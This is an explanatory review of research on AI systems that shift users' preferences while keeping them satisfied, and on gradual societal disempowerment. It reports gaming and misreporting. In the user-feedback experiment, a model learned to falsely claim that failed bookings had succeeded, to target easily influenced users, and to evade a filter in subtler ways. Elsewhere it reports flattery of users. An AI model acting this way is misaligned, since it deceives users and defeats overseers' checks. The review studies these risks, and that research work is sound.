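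ParetoUD's weakness is that it gives every reachable self a veto, including selves that only manipulation would produce. Suppose the system could teach natural Bob to check sources. He would welcome the lessons, but conspiracy-theorist Bob might rate them as worse than the system doing nothing. The system would then have to withhold them, even though Bob has never been a conspiracy theorist.

### The same numbers, a different verdict

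Bob's scores come from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her. While tired, she scores nudges at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the other system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Yet the two cases have the same scores and the same pattern of change, so a formula that uses only these has to recommend influence in both or in neither. Not everyone will share these intuitions, and Carroll and colleagues allow that nudging a tired person who doesn't want it may be paternalistic. But anyone who judges one case differently from the other must be relying on something the formula leaves out.

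Diana may have hired the trainer for this purpose, while nobody told Bob what the system was doing. The conspiracy theories might also distort his judgment in a way the nudge doesn't distort hers. Theories of authenticity rely on facts like these. Designers could add such facts to the model's description of the world, but they would first have to decide which ones matter and how much. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people in their model can't directly score a change in themselves, so Bob can score being shown conspiracy theories but not becoming someone who likes them.

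### From the model to real training

Existing training methods roughly correspond to some of the eight objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, count clicks and other engagement as they happen, which resembles real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use for chatbots, people compare finished answers and training favours the kind they choose. This resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. It is closer to myopic reward if each whole answer counts as a step.

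Carroll and colleagues need three simplifying assumptions to make these comparisons:

- The system's information about the situation is enough to identify the person's cognitive state.
- People in the same situation and cognitive state respond to the system's actions in the same way, so training on some people carries over to others.
- Training covers the range of situations and cognitive states that the system will meet later.

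None of these assumptions is fully realistic. When they don't hold, a learned reward function mixes the judgments of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues compare this mixture to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose, and think it could still encourage unwanted influence. Chatbot companies also often pay people to rate answers to someone else's questions. The system then has an incentive to influence the rater, which may or may not involve influencing the user.

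The model also assumes that we know a person's possible cognitive states and what would happen if the system did nothing. In practice, researchers would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues think assuming full knowledge of people's scores strengthens their conclusion, because no objective works well even then. Still, the model only identifies the policies that would earn the most reward, and real training might never find them.

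### What models learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback leads a language model to manipulate or deceive users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and each round of training made it more likely to give the kinds of answers that had been rated highly. The conversations were about personal problems, travel and other bookings, risky decisions and politics.

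Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, and in political conversations it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. When users were unsure about a risky choice, the model played down the disadvantages, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

The booking conversations are closest to Aesop's fable, in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes calls them sour. The booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings if the model admitted this. The model often learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but sometimes it suggested that the trip might not be a good idea, for instance because of the weather.

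For conversations about personal problems, the researchers also made only some users easy to win over with harmful answers. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information and behaved badly only with them. An average satisfaction score could easily hide this, because the other 98% got appropriate answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

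Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did not reduce harmful behaviour by much. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers a false sense of security.
- **Filtering the training data.** Another model removed conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it stopped the model from lying and led it to talk users out of their trips instead. A false confirmation comes to light at the airport, whereas someone who has lost interest in a trip may never complain.

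The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence about the model's aims, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answers. But it suggests that a model's own explanation is a poor safeguard. Training also increased problematic behaviour in Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

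These results show that a model can learn through training to find weaknesses in the people who rate it, even over conversations of one or two turns. They are much weaker evidence that training changes what people want. The researchers used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and in most cases the model flattered or deceived them instead of giving them new wants. The conversations about risky decisions came closest, but there the simulation gave users a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which similar training led models to convince human raters that wrong answers were right, but that study concerns beliefs about facts, not wants. Sharma and colleagues have tested the separate question of whether a preference model favours answers that disempower users.

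### Shorter horizons

A system that maximises real-time reward over one or two steps would leave natural Bob alone, so developers might stop systems from planning ahead. This removes influence that takes a long time to carry out or to increase reward. But it encourages influence that increases reward immediately and does damage later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the system less afterwards, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

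No single planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. With a shorter horizon, the system has too little time to make up the early losses, and with a longer one, the later rewards fall so low that doing nothing earns more.

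It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system made only one choice at a time, but its predictions depended on what it would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, it can end up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session.

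### Asking people afterwards, and before

L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objects that the nudge itself may have produced this approval. The change in Bob, the conspiracy theorist, would pass Paul and Sunstein's test because he would approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew therefore requires that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

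Natural Bob would presumably refuse, so this condition protects him. It could still allow nudging Diana, even though she doesn't want it while she is tired, because Pettigrew asks for people's overall judgment, which gives some weight to what they value at other times. Diana could hate the nudge while she is on the couch and still judge overall that the trainer should go ahead.

This is the most promising way to separate the two cases using only people's own judgments. However, an ordinary rating won't show whether Diana is reporting her mood or her overall view. The condition also does little to protect people if earlier influence has prepared them to agree. A system that first made Bob curious about conspiracy theories might then get his sincere permission to show him more.

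### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP. They argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, and that designers should therefore govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model separates beliefs from preferences, and divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. It also separates a system's actions from the way it presents choices, which designers and institutions control. A system should try to improve people's well-being within five constraints:

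- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject what happened when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs affect what they want.
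- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unclear what a person wants, the system should preserve their future options.

Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he would be judging the change as a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity might, because his new wants depend on false beliefs. It would also distinguish him from Diana, who can exercise without her beliefs becoming less accurate. But it would not stop a system from making people lose interest in politics by showing them only true, enjoyable facts about birds.

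Bounded influence applies more widely. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time $t$ by

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between the preferences expected under the two policies. They limit both the sum of these distances over time and the distance at each step.

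For example, suppose residents' interest in the town budget would stay at 8 out of 10 without the operators' messages, and the messages lower it by half a point a year. After four years, interest is 2 points below that baseline. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each step as a limit on speed, but their formula compares people with the baseline rather than with the previous year. Even this slow decline would therefore exceed a limit of 1 point in the third year. The calculation should also treat each person separately, because a system that moved 2% of residents by 5 points and left everyone else alone would shift the average by only 0.1 points.

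The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe what residents would have wanted without the messages. It may also be a poor standard. A strict limit on influence might have stopped an AI system from prompting the women Nussbaum describes in Andhra Pradesh to demand clean water. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing against no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure the distances and where to set the limits, and they report no experiments. Their proposal is therefore mainly a list of what designers would have to decide.

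### Norms for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for general-purpose AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change and depend on context. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, much as we expect a doctor or a teacher to meet certain standards whatever a particular patient or pupil wants. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The paper adds that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms.

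Roles supply some of the information missing from Bob's and Diana's scores. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging reluctant people to exercise, provided the client can end the arrangement, but a recommender system's job doesn't include turning people into conspiracy theorists, even if they are satisfied afterwards. A good travel agent who can't book a flight says so instead of disparaging the destination. A norm can therefore forbid a method of influence without anyone deciding which of a person's selves is the right judge.

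But developers still have to train systems to follow the norms. If they reward answers that a human or another model rates as fitting for a good assistant, the system may learn to influence or evade that judge. The filter in the booking experiment was such a judge, and the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings.

Agreement on norms may also come too late. The town could forbid its budget system from trying to affect how much residents care about the budget. Residents have a reason to insist on this rule before the system starts sending messages. Once the messages have made them care less, most may not come to the meeting where the rule is negotiated.

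## What people using AI report and what happens to them

Most Americans say that AI has been good for them. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79% of 1,025 respondents said AI had a positive overall influence on their lives, and about 4% said it had a negative one. These answers may be accurate, or AI systems may have changed what people want, as can happen in Carroll and colleagues' models. Williams and colleagues' experiment can't show which explanation is right, because language models played the users.

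To support the masking claim, a study would have to show that people lost power, that their wants changed, and that they stayed satisfied. Studies of AI users have mostly looked for only part of this. Researchers need to compare users with people who didn't have the same experience to show that wants changed, and they need a measure of harm other than users' satisfaction to show a harm that users don't notice.

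### False beliefs and borrowed judgments

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. One model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

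- **Reality distortion:** the user may come to believe something false. In a severe case, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves actions that should express their own values to Claude, for instance by sending a partner the exact messages it wrote.

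These ratings measure only the potential for situational disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could disempower patients by virtue of controlling their access to medicine and much of what they know about their health, though a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, someone who sends their partner a message that Claude wrote may mean everything it says.

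Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

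The researchers also looked for signs that reality distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They checked moderate cases as well as severe ones, so this figure doesn't mean that most of the severe cases led to actual distortion. The true rate is probably higher, since people may never return to tell Claude what they did.

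In these cases, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most still believed the theory at the end of the conversation. This is fairly direct evidence of harm that users don't notice, but it doesn't show that their wants changed. Someone who confronts a neighbour they wrongly believe is spying on them may want the same privacy as before.

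### Ratings from satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues then analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Signs of actual distortion in the December sample | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
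|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment distortion | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action distortion | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Users who had adopted false beliefs were more satisfied than average, while those who had acted against their own values were less satisfied than average. The second group's low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified this group largely by users' regret, as when someone wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. A user who never realised that a message misrepresented them would not have been included, and might have given Claude a thumbs up.

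The ratings have other limits. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up may have been for some other part of the exchange. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and all of them used one company's assistant. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's wants changed over time.

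High ratings matter partly because developers often train AI systems with a preference model, which learns from human ratings to score answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model gives higher scores to disempowering answers. They used Claude to help write 360 artificial conversations, choosing ones that readily produced such answers. They then generated 32 replies to each conversation and selected the reply that a preference model scored highest from samples of different sizes.

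The preference model chose disempowering replies at nearly the same rate however many options it had. The rate would have risen with more options if the model favored these replies, and fallen if it penalized them. Users' ratings suggest that they strongly like such replies. The model did not show the same strong preference, but it did little to discourage the replies either. Suppose 40% of the replies to a worried user simply tell them to leave their partner. A preference model that scored these replies no higher or lower than others would choose one about 40% of the time, so training with it would leave them about as common.

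Situational disempowerment differs from losing influence over society, since a user who adopts a conspiracy theory can still vote. Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, giving the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The 0.076% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people are losing power.

People can hand work to an AI system without giving up control of it. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A team at Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. But in almost three out of four conversations, people decided what to aim for and Claude played a supporting role, and they tended to rework its output before using it. The findings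 don't show that people's wants changed or that they were harmed without noticing, although the team noted that people varied in how well they understood the results.

### Advice that flatters

Experiments can show more clearly whether AI advice changes people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users. They gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post they used, but the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

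The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or was less ready to agree. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in an earlier experiment with 804 people, who only read about someone else's conflict and an AI system's response to it.

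In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering system more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason they became less willing to apologise is that the flattering system's answers mentioned the other person less often and considered that person's point of view less.

This is better evidence of changed wants than Sharma and colleagues have, because being less willing to apologise is a change in what someone wants to do. But everyone in the experiment got advice from a chatbot, so the difference could come partly from the less flattering chatbot making people more willing to apologise. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised.

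It is less clear that the flattering chatbot harmed people without their noticing. In the conflicts from the forum, outsiders had judged the writer to be wrong, so making the writer surer of being right was probably a mistake. But the researchers asked the 800 people for more ambiguous conflicts, and some of those people may have had nothing to apologise for. Their reluctance to apologise was also not an adaptive preference, because no one had lost any options.

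Flattery may also have become less common. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Anthropic study, clearly flattering replies appeared in 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's in spring 2026. By September, the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%.

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) state their main finding in their paper's title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. If people respond by confiding in their friends less, they could sincerely prefer the AI because it has made talking to friends less appealing, even if it supports them no better than their friends used to.

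### Influence without an argument

A writing assistant can influence people even when they don't ask for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest ways of continuing their sentences that favoured one side.

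The assistant's suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased. They may have come to agree with the suggested view because they had just spent several minutes putting it into words.

This experiment shows that people were influenced without noticing, but it doesn't show that they were harmed, since the view they moved towards may have been correct. An opinion about social media is also not quite a want, although it could affect whether someone wants stricter laws. The experiment is still relevant to history (b) of the town case, because it suggests that people can change their minds under a deliberate influence they don't detect.

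Chatbots that seek a relationship with their users raise a different problem, because people can want something more while liking it less. Someone may enjoy talking to a chatbot in the first week and find it dull by the fourth, but feel uneasy on any day they skip. If surveyed over that time, they would report enjoying it less but say they would miss it more. Frankfurt's smoker similarly craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't. To detect this kind of dependence, researchers have to measure liking and wanting separately.

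General measures of well-being may not reveal much about disempowerment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that earlier studies lasting a few weeks, including one of human-AI relationships by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, found limited evidence that well-being changed. That result is equally compatible with users becoming more attached and with nothing important happening to them.

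### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when people stop using AI. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and a control group to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites.

People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person and felt they had more social support, but did not spend significantly more or less time working. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work.

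Participants who had gone two weeks without AI were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after the experiment ended. They also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, although neither difference had been significant when the experiment ended. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly at either point.

These results suggest that using AI can have a downside that people don't notice. Before the experiment, participants could presumably have said how lonely they were, but they would have found it hard to tell how much of that came from asking ChatGPT instead of a colleague. Each question saves a little time, and people can end up seeing less of others without ever deciding to. However, the researchers didn't ask participants beforehand whether they thought AI made them lonelier, so some may have already suspected it.

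The size of the effect is uncertain. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the people who depended on it most.

The experiment provides little evidence that people's wants changed. Those who had gone without AI later reported using it less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

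Loneliness also doesn't measure power, since a popular employee may have no say over their working conditions. Feeling autonomous is more closely related to power, but it doesn't measure how much power someone has either.

### Losses that people notice

Some users notice what they are losing. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment with about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management. They did a writing task typical of their jobs in one of three ways: without AI, by developing their own ideas with its help, or by copying and pasting its answers. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

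People who had copied answers felt nearly 20% less ownership of their work than people who had written it themselves. They also found it nearly 10% less meaningful and were less confident that they could do it alone. The differences in meaning and confidence persisted after the second task. Developing ideas with AI made little or no difference.

But copying also made the first task more enjoyable and people more satisfied with the result, with gains of up to 29%. A manager who asked employees only whether they were happy with their reports would have concluded that copying was an improvement, and would have missed that the work felt less like their own. The experiment is evidence that people do notice such losses, but it also shows that their satisfaction can rise even when they do.

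The second task may also show a change in wants. People who had copied answers before were 21% less satisfied with what they wrote without help than people who had written both texts themselves. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks passive use makes people reluctant to do the work manually. If so, having had an easier option makes them value their own writing less, whereas the fox disparages the grapes because he can't reach them. But the whole experiment took less than half an hour, so people may simply have been disappointed at having to do something the hard way.

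People also report losses they have noticed themselves. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" A technical support specialist in the United States says they were laid off because their company wanted to use an AI system instead. The specialist lost income and a position from which to influence other people's decisions, and nothing in the account suggests that they have stopped minding. These are individual stories, so they don't show how many people in the same situation would complain.

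### Feeling capable with an AI system

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt. About 70% of users said their lives were going well or very well, similar to the share in the general public. Over the six months, only the score for feeling capable fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among users aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27.

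How much people used Claude was barely related to their well-being. Using AI deliberately rather than out of habit was more closely related to it, especially to self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Deliberate use may be good for people, or people who know their own minds may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Between March and September, users became less likely to agree that they could control how much they used AI. They noticed some loss of control even though their life satisfaction did not change significantly.

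Of 535 users interviewed about their abilities, 15% described a skill that had got worse, such as coding, writing, careful reading or thinking independently. Yet 虎嗅网 reports that they did not rate themselves as significantly less capable overall than other users did. The same was true of people who had handed a skill over to AI. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count AI's abilities as part of their own.

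They may be right to. Suppose a programmer called Ben used to build websites by himself. He now builds the same ones with Claude and has forgotten much of how to do it alone. He rates himself 4 out of 5 both times. As long as he has access to Claude, he has no fewer options than before, so his rating doesn't hide a loss of power, though it does hide his new dependence on a company that could raise its prices or close his account. Pettit would think this dependence matters even if the company never does either.

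Many of the new skills people reported also depend on AI. In the same interviews, 80% of users said they had improved a skill or acquired a new one, but 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of improvements in existing skills.

Users who felt that they had no choice about AI were less content, and people who had reluctantly accepted it tended to report lower well-being. One user missed writing code by hand but thought there was no going back. These users fit Breakey's description of resignation, in which people give up hope of changing their situation but still want what they have lost. Their response differs from the pattern in Laurin and colleagues' experiments, which suggest that people warm to a change once it seems final.

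Anthropic's study doesn't establish that AI caused any of these changes. It had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and nobody tested users' actual skills. September is also when many young people start a course or a new job, which might explain why they felt less capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, adds that the researchers wrote their own questions instead of using established scales, and that only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. Faisal also cites Christopher Ferguson, a psychology professor who pointed to Anthropic's conflict of interest but said the findings matched his own observations. Other surveys also leave the cause unclear. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression, but depression may also lead people to use AI more.

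The study therefore doesn't show that users' wants changed, and its evidence of unnoticed harm is mixed. Users who described a weaker skill had noticed it, but it didn't show up in their answers to a general question about how capable they felt. People's ratings of their relationships also didn't change significantly, although 7% of the 578 users interviewed about their relationships had begun to turn to AI for help instead of other people. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a stable rating doesn't show how someone would feel if they went back to asking a colleague.

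A better survey could ask Ben how capable he feels with Claude and how capable he would feel without it. His second answer would be partly guesswork, so the researchers could also ask him to build a small website by himself. If he managed it easily, he would still have the skill and might just prefer not to use it. If he failed but had expected to succeed, they would have found a loss he had not noticed.

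## Whether a whole society could be content and miss its loss of influence

Ben, the programmer, can find out how much skill he has lost by trying to build a website without Claude. People in general would find it harder to tell how much influence they have lost. One citizen's vote rarely decides an election, and one shopper's purchases rarely change what a supermarket stocks. If everyone's votes and purchases came to matter less, each person would notice very little difference.

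Sharma and colleagues describe how situational disempowerment could contribute to a society's loss of influence. If it were substantial among people who work with AI systems, the work that people and AI produced together might express human values less faithfully. These human-AI teams could still outcompete people working alone, so important work would drift away from those values. As people lost their roles in the economy and culture, they would also have fewer ways to influence either.

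### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that the economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has reasons to educate people and not to provoke them too far.

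Rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that other states could become similarly unresponsive if AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue. People could still strike, but strikes wouldn't hurt employers who no longer needed workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, and they would almost certainly notice this. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks.

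People can grow richer while losing influence. Suppose people own 90% of an economy's capital and AI systems control the other 10%. Both reinvest all their returns, which are 5% a year for people and 10% for AI systems. After 50 years, people have 11 times as much capital as before, but their share of the total has fallen to 47%. After 100 years, they have more than 130 times as much, but only 8% of the total.

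Relative disempowerment in politics might look like good government. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue. But politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, until voters and politicians play little part in the main decisions.

Prosperity could hide this shift, but Kulveit and colleagues' main reason for doubting that people would stop it is their view that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. People might see this happening and still be unable to prevent it. Evidence that people would notice they were losing influence is therefore not evidence that they would keep their influence.

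### Culture and what people want

Kulveit and colleagues add in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Their example is the modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life, which would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. If AI systems produced most stories, news and advice, they could affect how much people value having influence.

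Cultures that badly damaged their communities have so far tended to disappear along with them, which has limited how much harm a culture could do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken once AI systems could create and spread culture without depending on people.

They compare the possible result to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways these peoples' cultures are more expressive than ever, because modern tools help artists make more elaborate traditional art and reach more people. Yet they are marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture might similarly flourish while most of what shapes society happens outside it.

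The comparison shows that a culture can be lively without being powerful. But many Indigenous people campaign for land and self-government, so it doesn't show that the members of such a culture fail to notice their lack of power.

### The society-wide masking argument

A complete argument that a contented society could overlook its loss of influence needs four premises, some of which go beyond what Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

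| | Premise | Do Kulveit and colleagues state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | People stay prosperous while their influence shrinks | Yes, as one possible outcome |
| Culture | AI systems produce most culture, and people come to care less about having influence | They state that AI could dominate culture and that culture shapes wants, but not that people would stop caring about influence |
| Generations | People born after the loss never held the lost powers and don't miss them | No |
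| Feedback | Votes, purchases and ratings express only what people want now, so they don't reveal the loss | No, although they argue that votes and purchases would have less effect |

If all four premises are true, people have little to complain about, little wish for more influence and no memory of having had it. The usual ways of finding out what people want would then indicate that all is well.

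### Comfort and public opinion in 2026

People might not stay content, because many could lose their jobs before anyone arranged to support them, and panel studies suggest that people don't get used to unemployment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as largely passive. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. He concludes that people are unlikely to become disempowered without at least attempting a serious revolt.

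Americans are already uneasy about AI. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

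People can worry about AI in general and still like what it does for them. Most respondents to the MIT Media Lab survey said AI had been good for them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, found much gloomier expectations. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 23% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and only 16% expected a positive effect on society. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that people's satisfaction with their own use of AI doesn't reliably indicate how they feel about its effect on society.

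This is good evidence that Americans are not contented now, but we can't infer from it how they would feel if AI had already made them rich. The Luddites and the screenwriters were defending their livelihoods, so people with a generous income may not resist as they did. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that he expects there may be a long period in which people have lost power but are enjoying their "luxury apartments". Jedlička also allows that disempowerment could last a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

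However, Duvenaud doesn't expect voters to be content throughout. He imagines them repeatedly electing politicians who promise to keep humans in charge but can't because of competition. These voters would know they had lost influence, and would presumably become less satisfied with the government.

### Whether people would still shape culture

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose control of culture. He argues that even if AI systems produce most of it, people who keep their wealth will still decide what sells. People who consume harmful content will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better content will flourish. Others, including later generations, will then copy the people who do well.

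Kulveit replies that this treats people's wants as if they came from outside culture, when culture largely creates them. Cultural influence also doesn't require wealth. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can affect the opinions of rich people. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners who only want to make money may not care what the content does to its audience, as with clickbait today.

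Copying successful people also protects against some harms better than others. Someone who watches videos all day may lose their job and friends, which discourages others from copying them, but someone who has stopped caring about politics can still have a good career, a happy family and plenty of admirers. Davidson's mechanism could therefore protect people from addictive content without preventing them from losing interest in influence.

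One commenter on the post is optimistic for a different reason. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because hardly anyone who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. If AI makes entertaining writing cheap, people who want humans to keep power won't need much money to compete. Even with 1% of the AI systems that produce content, they might make material as engaging as their opponents'. This would help as long as audiences still wanted to read arguments for human power, but under the culture premise, they wouldn't.

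Davidson also doubts that people would lose economic power, because they could own the capital and let AI systems invest it for them. Kulveit replies that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter points out, however, that kings did not lose their powers quietly, citing the executions of Charles I and Louis XVI.

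### People who never had the power

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that young adults have become more worried about AI. Their worry should have fallen if growing up with AI made people comfortable with it. The table shows the percentage of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2026 |
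|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% |

Concern rose most among adults under 30, who had been the least concerned group, and 73% of them now think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But these adults fear losing work they grew up expecting to have, whereas the generations premise is about people who never expected to work.

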